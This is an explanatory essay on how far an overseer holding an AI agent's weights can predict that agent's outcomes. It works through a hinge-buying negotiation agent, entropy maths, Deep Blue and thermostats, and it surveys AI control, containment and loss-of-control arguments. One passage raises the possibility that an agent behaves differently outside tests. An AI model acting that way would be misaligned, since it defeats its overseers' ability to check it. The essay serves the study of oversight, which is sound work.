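# Why overseers can run an AI policy but cannot run the world it acts in

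## Running a policy and predicting what it brings about

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model on a situation and read its response before anything in the world depends on that response. This gives the people responsible for an AI system a way to find out in advance what it will do, which managers don't have with their employees or governments with one another.

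Overseers also need to know what the AI's outputs will bring about. An output has consequences only after software, people, companies or markets react to it, and having the model's weights doesn't give overseers a copy of any of these. A bank might know every word of the message its AI will send to a customer and still have little idea whether the customer will close the account. Oversight therefore involves forecasting both the AI's next output and the state of affairs that a whole series of outputs will produce. Running the model provides the first forecast almost directly, but there is a simple argument that it helps much less with the second. Stating that argument precisely requires a few definitions.

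### A purchasing agent and its surroundings

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as an email account, over many steps. Some agents already buy things. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies can give agents a budget and rules for choosing software. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that agents are also negotiating supplier contracts, and that companies have yet to work out how much authority the agents should have.

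Suppose a furniture maker needs 10,000 steel hinges within six weeks. It gives an agent a budget of $20,000 and an email account. The agent writes to three suppliers, reads their replies, haggles and places an order. The furniture maker is the overseer, the person or organisation responsible for the AI system, and it runs the model on its own machines from weights it holds.

The agent's policy is the rule that gives its next output from its history, the full record of what it has observed and done. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from a history to a probability distribution over actions. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) puts the user's goal at the start of the history, so the furniture maker's instructions count as the first input. The policy usually gives odds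 rather than one fixed reply. If a supplier quotes $2.10 a hinge, which is over budget, the odds might be 70% for a counter-offer of $1.80, 25% for a question about bulk discounts and 5% for something else. The model's weights determine those odds, and a random draw picks the email that goes out.

The environment is everything that receives the agent's outputs and produces its next inputs. In the example, this includes the mail server, three sales managers, their stock records, the steel market and the haulage firms. Li and colleagues model an environment as a system with a hidden state that the agent sees only part of. For instance, a sales manager's email contains a price, but not the lowest price the manager would accept or the fact that the warehouse is half empty.

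A trajectory is the alternating sequence of outputs and responses, such as an offer, a reply, a counter-offer, another reply, an order and a confirmation. The horizon is the number of steps before somebody judges the result, and the outcome is the state of affairs at that point. The horizon is a choice, so the furniture maker could judge the agent when the supplier signs, when the hinges arrive, or a year later when customers find out whether the hinges rust. Horizons can be very long. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year, with adversarial suppliers and late deliveries, over many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

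These definitions fit together in one formula. Write a for an output of the agent, o for an input that it receives, and h for the history up to and including the latest input. Write π for the policy and E for the environment. Given the opening input, the probability of a trajectory is

P(trajectory) = π(a₁ | h₁) × E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × E(o₃ | h₂, a₂) × …

and so on up to the horizon. The probability of an outcome is the sum of this quantity over every trajectory that ends in it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) states the general point: a policy defines a probability distribution over trajectories once there is also an environment and a starting state. The policy alone defines no such distribution. An overseer who holds the weights can calculate any π term in the product, for any history that the overseer can write down. The weights do not supply the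 E terms.

### What weight access permits

People outside an AI company usually have less access than an overseer who has the model's weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts the access outside evaluators might get into three levels. Black-box access lets them send queries and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Evaluators who can test only the deployed product also face problems that an overseer with the weights does not. The product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and query limits can leave evaluators with too little data for a statistically sound result.

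Such an overseer's most distinctive ability is resetting the model exactly. When the quote of $2.10 arrives, the furniture maker can save the history, let the model write a reply, delete the reply and start again from the same place. The deleted reply doesn't affect the next one, because the model's output depends only on its weights and the history.

In practice, getting a model to repeat its output exactly takes some engineering. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which the company gave one open-weight model the same request for information about Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take its most probable next token, so the texts should all have matched, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,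 New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server handles requests in batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, and this changes the rounding. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculation so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculation was slower, and on a smaller model a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. An overseer can choose the slower calculation only if it runs the model itself rather than using somebody else's server.

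When the policy is random by design, the overseer can estimate an output's probability by sampling repeatedly and counting. In a thousand replies to the same quote, an output with a true probability of 5% will appear about 50 times, and the estimate will have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Sampling can easily miss rarer outputs, since one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 99% chance of not appearing in the thousand replies. If the overseer already suspects a particular reply, they can compute its probability directly from the weights.

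The overseer can also change the input. The furniture maker can edit the supplier's email to raise the quote to $2.60, add a false deadline, or offer a discount in exchange for the names of the supplier's rivals, and see how the agent's reply changes. Because the weights are a file that can be copied, the furniture maker can, with enough machines, run a thousand copies of the agent at once, each on a different version of the email.

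Even so, nobody can try everything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast space of possible inputs. The number of histories also grows exponentially with the horizon. If each supplier email could be one of only ten kinds, a negotiation with ten such emails would have ten billion possible histories. An overseer can look up the policy's behaviour on any one of them but cannot list its behaviour on all of them. (How much this kind of access helps with controlling AI in general is a matter of dispute between Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope and critics such as Steven Byrnes, who questions even the terms "black box" and "white box" in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.)

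### Deep Blue and Vingean uncertainty

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, describes becoming less confident about an intelligent program's exact actions while becoming more confident about where they will lead. The standard example is IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, because they could then have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. Yet they knew that it would try to win, and they had good reason to think that it would play very well. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* raises the same puzzle about Kasparov. A weak player would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, so the belief that Kasparov is stronger must instead affect the player's prediction of who will win.

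All of this concerns a person thinking unaided. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that someone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid", and a reader's comment below the entry notes that a person could in principle do Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches against Kasparov. A three-minute search at that rate covers about 23 billion positions. Someone working by hand at one position a second would need more than 700 years to find a single move.

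The programmers' much quicker method was to set up the position and run the machine. The run might not produce the exact move the machine would make in a game, because Deep Blue divided its search among hundreds of processors and small differences in timing could affect how the work proceeded. Campbell and colleagues therefore describe the search as non-deterministic. But a run would produce a move that the machine might well play, which the programmers could not reliably do by thinking, however long they spent.

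A spectator can guess the winner of a chess game more easily than the machine's next move, but for somebody who can run the machine on the current position, the next move is easier to predict. The programmers could not run Kasparov, so they could not find out in advance which positions their machine would face.

### The argument in four premises

Earlier work has made parts of this argument, mostly about AI far more capable than people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argued that strictly containing such a system would require simulating a program whose input might be as complex as the state of the world, which they considered infeasible. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, observes that an advanced AI's outputs take effect only through the real world, which is vast and which people only partly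 understand. It concludes that nobody can tell from inspecting the outputs whether the results will be good. The version below also applies to AI that is no more capable than its overseer, such as an agent that buys hinges.

1. An overseer can get the policy's output on any input that the overseer can construct. If the furniture maker can write an email in a supplier's name, it can show the agent that email and read the reply. The premise does not cover emails that nobody at the company thinks of writing.

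2. The outcome depends on inputs that the environment produces in response. The supplier's second email answers the agent's first counter-offer, and a different counter-offer might have drawn a different answer. A record of how the agent handles one fixed script of supplier emails is therefore not yet a forecast of the negotiation.

3. Nobody can copy or replay the environment. Once a sales manager has read a very low offer, the furniture maker cannot return the manager to the moment before reading it and try a higher one. Li and colleagues call real-world environments "inherently irreproducible".

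4. Substitutes for the environment contain errors that matter over long horizons. A substitute might be a person playing the supplier, a program that simulates one, or another AI model. Anthropic's *Project Vend* used the first kind. An agent based on the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its office, with an email tool for contacting wholesalers. The tool sent no real emails, and staff of a partner company, Andon Labs, played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent. The premise is about fidelity, or how closely a stand-in responds as the real thing would. It says that wherever the two differ, the agent's later inputs can differ as well, and that over enough steps this can change the outcome.

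According to the argument, the overseer's predictive advantage (how much better someone with the weights can predict something than someone without them) shrinks as the forecast moves from outputs to outcomes. Suppose one forecaster can run the purchasing agent and another has only read some of its old emails. The first can give close to the true odds of how the agent will answer a particular quote, while the second has to guess. But to forecast whether 10,000 sound hinges will arrive within six weeks for less than $20,000, both have to guess about the suppliers, the price of steel and the haulage firms. The first forecaster still knows more about one party to the negotiation, which may still help, but less than it did in predicting the agent's answer.

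How much less is an open question that the premises do not settle, and the answer differs from one environment to another. Suppose the furniture maker has the same agent tidy the files on an isolated computer, and can save and restore the whole machine. The company can then rerun the surroundings along with the policy, and the forecaster who holds the weights may predict the final state of the files nearly as well as the next command. A chess opponent cannot be restored in this way, but the rules of chess are known exactly. With the hinges, the result may depend on whether a sales manager whom the company has never met is short of orders that month.

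## How uncertainty about an outcome divides between the AI and its surroundings

A trajectory's probability is the product of policy terms and environment terms. An overseer can calculate the policy terms from the AI's weights but needs other knowledge to calculate the environment terms. Uncertainty about the trajectory likewise divides into a part from the policy and a part from the environment.

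### Policy terms and environment terms

With the two kinds of term grouped, the product for a trajectory of n steps is

P(a₁, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ₊₁ | o₁) = [π(a₁ | h₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ)] × [E(o₂ | h₁, a₁) × … × E(oₙ₊₁ | hₙ, aₙ)]

As before, aₜ is the agent's output at step t, oₜ₊₁ is the environment's response to it, and hₜ is the history up to that output. The vertical bar means "given".

Suppose the furniture maker runs its agent on a quote of $2.10 and finds that it offers $1.80 in 70% of runs. If the supplier would accept that offer 20% of the time, the chance that the agent makes it and the supplier accepts is 14%. If the supplier would accept 60% of the time, the chance is 42%. The furniture maker can get the 70% by running the agent's weights, but it cannot use them to choose between 14% and 42%.

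The same product appears in several fields. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses it to work out people's goals from their behaviour, and *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that books flights. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) has a compact notation for the two brackets. In the letters used here, it is P(A‖O) and P(O‖A), where A is all of the agent's outputs and O is all of the responses. The double bar means "causally conditioned on", so each term may depend only on what has already happened.

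Ziebart and colleagues took the notation from Gerhard Kramer, who built on James Massey's 1990 work. In *Directed Information*, Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Hans Marko, who wanted a mathematical way to describe two-way conversation in the 1960s and tried it on the behaviour of a pair of monkeys.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures how unsure a forecaster is. Roughly, it is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that the forecaster would have to ask to find out what happened, and its unit is the bit. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

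H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90% chance has 0.47 bits, and a certainty has none. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the likely result is good, so a deal with a 30% chance of closing has the same entropy as one with a 70% chance.

Entropies add up in a convenient way, which mathematicians call the chain rule. The uncertainty about two things together equals the uncertainty about the first, plus the average uncertainty that remains about the second when the forecaster knows the first. Applying this at every step of a trajectory gives

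H(A, O) = H(A‖O) + H(O‖A)

The first term on the right sums the forecaster's uncertainty about each of the AI's outputs, given everything before it. The second sums the forecaster's uncertainty about each response from the environment, given everything before it, including the output it answers. Gleave and Toyer derive this split and call the environment's part "state transition entropy". Oh and colleagues derive a version for AI agents that also counts uncertainty about the user's opening request.

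If a policy always gives the same output for the same history, an overseer who can run it has no uncertainty about what the AI will do after a given history, but remains just as uncertain about how its surroundings will respond. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about noisy tools and changing environments, whose contribution to the uncertainty nobody can estimate by examining the model.

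A policy that chooses at random also leaves the overseer with some uncertainty in the first term, sometimes a lot, because the weights give the odds of each output but not which one will be drawn. *Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) includes a toy problem with a single choice between two actions, in which the surroundings respond without randomness. By the paper's figures, learning the policy's weights removes only about an eighth of the uncertainty about the score, because the policy chooses between the two actions with nearly equal odds. An overseer who runs the model can remove the remaining uncertainty by fixing the random numbers in advance.

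### One offer and one reply

The split applies to trajectories, but the furniture maker mostly cares about the outcome. A simplified negotiation with one offer and one reply illustrates how different the two can be. The agent bargains either hard or softly, and an outsider without the weights thinks each is equally likely. The supplier agrees to a deal 50% of the time if the agent bargains hard and 90% if it bargains softly. The outsider and the overseer know these odds, and the agent always does the same thing in the same situation.

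The outsider puts the chance of a deal at 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. The overseer runs the policy and finds out which way the agent will bargain, so its uncertainty about the action falls from 1 bit to zero. Its uncertainty about the deal is 1 bit if the agent bargains hard and 0.47 bits if it bargains softly, an average of 0.73. Running the policy therefore removes an average of 0.15 of the 0.88 bits, or about 17%.

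The same run looks far more useful when measured over the trajectory. The outsider's uncertainty about the offer and the reply together is 1 + 0.73 = 1.73 bits, and the overseer has removed 58% of it. But most of what the overseer learned was about the offer and had little bearing on whether the supplier would agree.

In half of the cases, the overseer ends up less sure of the deal. When it learns that the agent will bargain hard, it must lower its forecast from 70% to 50%, which raises its uncertainty from 0.88 bits to 1. The new forecast is still better, because the outsider's 70% was too confident for a hard bargainer. A particular piece of information can increase a forecaster's uncertainty, even though information can't do so on average.

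By running the policy, the overseer learns when a deal is less likely, even though its yes-or-no guesses are right no more often than the outsider's. The outsider always guesses "deal" and is right 70% of the time. The overseer is right 90% of the time when the agent is soft and 50% when it is hard, which also averages 70%. Suppose that reserving hinges from a backup supplier costs $2,000 and that being left without any costs $5,000. The outsider sees a 30% chance of losing $5,000, an expected loss of $1,500, and makes no reservation. The overseer reserves only when the agent is about to bargain hard, so it pays $2,000 half the time and faces an expected loss of $500 the other half. That averages $1,250 per negotiation, $250 less than the outsider's expected loss.

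*Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) builds on John Kelly's 1956 result about gambling to explain how bits can also be turned into money. Suppose two gamblers bet on a long series of such negotiations, where a correct bet returns double the stake and a wrong one returns nothing. The best long-run strategy is to divide one's whole fortune between the two results in proportion to their chances. A gambler without the weights always puts 70% on a deal, and their fortune grows by about 9% per bet. A gambler who runs the policy first splits the money 50–50 or 90–10, and their fortune grows by about 20% per bet. The 0.15 bits is the difference between these growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

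The example also shows why the double bar is necessary. If the outsider later hears that the negotiation failed, they should raise their probability that the agent bargained hard from 50% to 83%. Ordinary conditional entropy includes this hindsight, which lowers the uncertainty about the offer to 0.85 bits. The causal version keeps it at 1 bit, because nobody has seen the reply when the agent makes its offer.

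### What decides the overseer's share

In some settings the overseer's share is 100%. Suppose an agent plays draughts against another program, and two forecasters both have a copy of that opponent, but only one has the agent's weights. The rules contain no chance, and both programs always make the same move in the same position. Every environment term is then either 0 or 1, and the environment's part of the entropy is zero, as Gleave and Toyer note for any deterministic world. The forecaster with the weights can play the whole game in advance and learn who wins. The other knows everything except the agent's moves and may still have no idea who will win. If a person replaces the opposing program, the opponent's moves add uncertainty, and the overseer's share falls below 100%.

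In cases between this one and the hinge example, the share depends first on how strongly the agent's choices affect the outcome. The table varies the supplier's odds in the hinge example but keeps the outsider's forecast at 70%, so the outsider's uncertainty is always 0.88 bits.

| Chance of a deal if the agent bargains hard | Chance if it bargains softly | Bits removed by running the policy | Share of the uncertainty |
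|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.03 | 4% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.15 | 17% |
| 40% | 100% | 0.40 | 45% |

If the agent's manner makes no difference to the supplier, the overseer has no advantage in predicting the deal, even though it can predict the offer perfectly. If the agent's manner has a modest effect on the outcome, the advantage is very small. Doubling the gap between the two chances of a deal from 20 to 40 percentage points roughly quadruples the agent's share of the uncertainty.

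*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the standard definition of a related measure, empowerment, as the largest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about the state that follows them. An overseer's advantage can be much smaller than this, because it also depends on how unsure other people are about what the agent will do. If the outsider is already 99% sure that the agent will bargain softly, their uncertainty about its manner is only about 0.08 bits. Running the policy can remove no more than that amount of uncertainty about the deal on average, however much a hard bargain would have changed the outcome.

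Influence also runs from the environment to the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) proves that an agent's plasticity, the degree to which its observations shape its actions, is the same quantity as the environment's empowerment over the agent. An agent that followed a fixed script would have no plasticity, and an overseer could know all its outputs before the negotiation began. A good negotiator has to adapt to what the supplier writes. The overseer can therefore find out the agent's first offer in advance, but can find out its fifth only by assuming a particular set of replies from the supplier.

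The share also depends on how random the responses are, and some of that apparent randomness would disappear if the forecaster knew more. For example, half of all suppliers might be short of orders and accept any hard bargain, while the other half reject every one, and both kinds accept a soft bargain 90% of the time. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind the supplier is would still see the same 50% and 90% chances of acceptance as before. If both forecasters learn the supplier's kind, the outsider's uncertainty about the deal falls on average from 0.88 to 0.64 bits, but running the policy now removes 0.41 bits of it (63%) instead of 0.15. This is because when a supplier rejects hard bargains, knowing how the agent will bargain is nearly enough to predict whether there will be a deal. Weight access is therefore more useful to an overseer who already understands the surroundings.

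Third, it matters whether the overseer can list the likely responses. A payment system might return one of five error codes, and the overseer can run the agent on all five beforehand. But a sales manager can write anything, so the overseer can run the agent only on the emails the overseer thought of.

In Furuta and colleagues' main experiment, the policy's share of the uncertainty varied widely between tasks. They generated 56,000 untrained policies at random, ran each 1,000 times on simulated control tasks, and measured how much knowing a policy's weights reduced uncertainty about its score. Their figures imply that knowing the weights removed about 15% of the uncertainty in a task where a jointed arm reaches for a target, and about 59% in one where a car has to rock itself out of a valley. In ten of the thirteen tasks, the share was between 22% and 50%. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026),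 in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, attribute the remaining uncertainty to variability in the environment.

These percentages are rough. A thousand runs per policy can capture only a limited amount of leftover randomness, so the shares for the noisiest tasks are probably too high. The comparison also assumes an outsider who knows nothing about the policy, whereas a real one may have watched the agent for months. Nkhumise and colleagues also found that the measure rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. That is a serious fault in a measure of difficulty, which Furuta and colleagues wanted, but it matters less for measuring how predictable the score is.

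Oh and colleagues measured how uncertain two language models were about their own outputs while handling retail and telecoms customers, leaving out the environment terms. They then tested whether this uncertainty was higher in the runs that failed. The two measures based on the models' output probabilities ranked a failed run above a successful one between 47% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Uncertainty in the agent's outputs was therefore a poor guide to how its tasks would end. This is only weak support for the argument, since averaging over a whole conversation is crude and a model can be confidently wrong.

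### Running the policy on every possible reply

An overseer might object that it doesn't need to guess what the supplier will write. It could run the agent on every reply the supplier might send, then on every reply to whatever the agent writes next, and so on, until it has a tree of all possible negotiations.

With three possible replies at each of ten steps, the tree has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete negotiations. If the agent always gives the same output for the same history, the overseer needs 29,524 runs to build the tree: one for the opening offer, three for the offers after the first reply, nine after the second, and so on. At ten seconds each, the runs would take about three and a half days on one machine, or five minutes with a thousand copies of the agent. But a tree with twenty steps has about 3.5 billion negotiations. If the agent could give either of two outputs at each step, even the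 ten-step tree would have about 60 million.

More computing power can help with the size of the tree, but it doesn't provide the missing probabilities for the supplier's branches. Suppose the agent reveals its full budget on 100 of the 59,049 branches, or less than 0.2%. If suppliers usually send the replies that lead there, those 100 branches could account for most real negotiations. Treating all the branches as equally likely would be a guess about suppliers. To do better, the overseer needs estimates of the E terms, and errors in those can build up over the steps.

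The tree can still rule things out. If the agent doesn't reveal its budget on any branch, it won't reveal it whichever of the listed replies arrive, and the overseer doesn't need to know how likely each reply is. If the policy chooses at random, the tree can put an upper limit on the probability that the agent reveals the budget. If that probability is at most 2% for the next email after every history in the tree, it is at most about 18% over ten emails, even if the supplier chooses every reply to get the agent to reveal the budget.

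Computer scientists have automated this kind of check, which they call model checking. It starts with a model of the environment that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of each next state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that adding a fixed policy to such a model leaves a chain of states with no open choices. A state is reachable if some path through the chain visits it, so to show that a harm cannot happen, a checker must show that no harmful state is reachable. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to do this for a language model. The method prompts the language model for an action in each reachable state and adds only the states that action can lead to. A program then calculates exactly whether the finished chain meets a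 safety requirement.

The method keeps the chain small by requiring a memoryless policy, whose action depends only on the current state. Two negotiations that reach the same price by different routes are then in the same state, so their branches merge. This does not work for an agent that rereads its whole email thread before each reply, because the route may affect what it writes next.

The guarantee also covers only what someone has put in the model. A check on emails can show that the agent never reveals its budget, but not that the hinges won't rust. If the supplier attaches a spreadsheet and the list of replies includes none, the proof does not cover anything the agent does after opening the file.

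## When an outcome is easier to predict than the steps towards it

Some outcomes are easier to predict than any of the steps that lead to them, although the argument so far suggests that outcomes are harder to predict than an AI's next output because they depend on so much else. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't guess which way the friend will turn at any junction but is confident of reaching the airport, because the friend will take another street if roadworks block one. If an AI agent adapts like this, its results could be predictable even though nobody can copy or replay its surroundings.

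### A thermostat and the weather

A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that a thermostat steers too. Someone who sets one to 20°C can predict the room's temperature as long as the heating works, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller that changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between the value it senses and the value someone has set. The controller does not forecast or measure the outside disturbance, yet the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the gap did. If the weather alone would make a room's temperature vary with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, a controller that good would cut this to about 0.2 degrees. Measured as entropy, the reduction is about 4.5 bits (log₂ 23.2).

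The controller's output, however, moved almost exactly opposite to the disturbance, with a correlation of −0.999. The temperature becomes easy to predict because the heating offsets changes in the weather, which makes the heating as hard to predict as the weather.

A controller's speed also matters. Kennaway's controller settled about a hundred times faster than the disturbance changed. A reader commenting on Understanding AI argues that fast control can make up for poor prediction. In the reader's example, the plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would disperse within milliseconds, but fast and not very smart control systems hold it steady.

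Steering also requires information. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* proves that

ΔH (with feedback) ≤ ΔH (without feedback) + I

where ΔH is the most that a controller can reduce uncertainty about the thing it controls, and I is the information it gathers about that thing's state. As *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains, each bit gathered is worth at most one extra bit of reduction. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent sees only emails, and no email reveals anything about rust. The agent then can't steer towards rust-free hinges any better than a fixed rule could, such as always ordering stainless steel.

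### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers expected it to play well although they couldn't predict its moves. Arbital has a thought experiment about where such an expectation comes from.

A club player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. A player with no idea what Deep Blue will do could give each of 20 legal moves 5%. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the player would write down for Deep Blue in the same position. The player therefore has the same expectations about either machine's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

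When Deep Blue makes a move that the player thought unlikely, the player should expect to do worse than before, because the move is probably good for a reason the player missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably just a bad move chosen at random, and the player should expect to win sooner.

A simplified game shows how this is possible. Suppose that in each of ten positions, three moves look equally good to the player, but one keeps the machine winning and the other two lose. The player knows that Deep Blue always finds the winning move but doesn't know which one it is, so the player gives each move a probability of one in three and is still certain that Deep Blue will win. RandomBlue has a one in 59,049 chance of choosing the winning move all ten times.

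A reasoner with unlimited computing power could not hold this combination of beliefs, because they would multiply the probabilities of the moves along each possible game, as in the formula for a trajectory, and get the same chance of winning for both machines. The player would have to work out which moves win to make their own beliefs consistent. They would then put nearly 100% on the winning move each time, and RandomBlue, drawing from these better probabilities, would play as well as Deep Blue.

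In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises*, readers discussed an earlier version of the experiment, in which a machine draws its moves from Yudkowsky's probabilities for Garry Kasparov's moves. One reader proposed a machine that draws from Kasparov's own probabilities instead. It would be very strong, though another reader thought its occasional slips would let Kasparov beat it. If Kasparov could solve chess completely, he and the machine would be equal.

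A third reader observed that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable from move to move, but the result is still easy to predict. A predictable result therefore does not by itself show that anything is steering. In the replies to *Belief in Intelligence*, readers made a similar point about pinball, where the ball always ends up in the hole. One answered that the chances of each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up, whereas predicting Kasparov's result also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

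*Vingean Agency* describes an agent that an observer can understand only through its goals, and says this agency disappears once the observer can calculate more than the agent can. A commenter replied that all useful simplifications have this property. Someone could calculate the forces from every molecule to predict that a helium balloon will rise, but the density of the gas gives the same answer. An overseer with the weights can calculate the agent's next move but can't run the whole interaction with a real supplier in advance, so it may still need the agent's goal to forecast the result.

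Forecasting from goals does not require the weights, though. Anyone who can see a thermostat's dial can predict the room's temperature. If an outsider is already almost sure that the agent will get its hinges, running the policy can add very little to the forecast. Steering can therefore make outcomes much more predictable than the four premises suggest without restoring the overseer's advantage over other forecasters. The weights are more useful for checking whether a forecast from goals is justified.

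### What prediction from goals requires

The visitor can predict that the car will reach the airport only if they know that the friend wants to go there, can plan a route and knows the city. The prediction also assumes that nobody equally capable is trying to stop the car.

A thermostat's goal is easy to know because it is shown on a dial. Kennaway notes that the equivalent setting in a living organism may be hard to discover. An AI model's weights have no labelled setting for its goal either, and an overseer checking whether an agent has the right goal can't start by assuming it does.

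Running the policy shows the overseer what moves the agent makes, but many goals can produce the same moves. Suppose the furniture maker wants to know whether its agent is trying to get good hinges or merely a signed contract. Either goal could lead the agent to answer a quote of $2.10 with an offer of $1.80, so a thousand runs on that quote may not distinguish them. Past outcomes may not distinguish them either. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from a compact description of what its past actions have brought about, but if every supplier so far has been honest, the past orders have produced both good hinges and signed contracts.

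The furniture maker overseeing the agent can do better by writing an email for which the two goals would lead to different actions, such as an offer of an immediate contract for hinges made of steel of doubtful quality. Access to the agent's weights makes such experiments easy to run. But the overseer has to think of the right email, and the agent may behave differently outside tests.

Some forecasts need only a rough idea of the goal. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine full of superconducting cables. An engineer could guess that the machine moves electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much larger forecast about an end state. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that the "one easy call" about superhuman AI is that people will lose control of it by default.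 Even if the AI's exact goal doesn't matter, this forecast depends on how capable the AI is compared with the people trying to keep control.

An agent may also fail in ways that no goal explains. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models from 2025 the same questions and coding tasks many times, usually at least 30. They divided the models' errors into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. An overseer who knew that a model had a slightly wrong goal would therefore have predicted only some of its failures on long tasks.

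Because this measure is a share, it can rise while a model makes fewer errors overall. The main tests also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to matter more where developers have specified the training objective badly. In a separate experiment, they trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

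Averaging several answers to the same question also reduced variance. Hägele and colleagues point out that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because there is usually no way to reset the world between attempts.

Competence is easier to measure than goals, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on research and customer-service tasks, running each model five times on each task. Its measure of consistency for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models. They tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in different orders. That wouldn't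 matter if they always reached the same result, as the driver does, but often they didn't.

When Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail at random 20% of the time, most agents succeeded nearly as often as before. But many did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. *The Ground of Optimization* describes a similar contrast in a robot that moves a vase. The robot can correct for somebody shifting the vase, but a small change to the robot itself may stop it working.

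The essay also stresses that any system can recover only from a limited range of disturbances. A building crew will replace walls that somebody removes overnight, but not if the disturbance destroys the materials or kills the crew. Past success can hide how close that limit is. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) describes "Friedman's thermostat", which keeps a house at a constant temperature by adjusting a furnace. The recorded indoor temperature does not correlate with either the weather or the furnace setting. Someone watching only the indoor temperature would get no warning that the furnace was close to full power.

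An opponent can make an outcome hard to predict even when an agent is highly competent and its goal is certain. Deep Blue was built to win at chess, but it lost its 1996 match against Kasparov 4–2 before beating him in 1997. In 2002 the program Deep Fritz and the world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew their eight-game match 4–4. When two sides are about equally strong, knowing that both want to win is very little help in predicting the winner.

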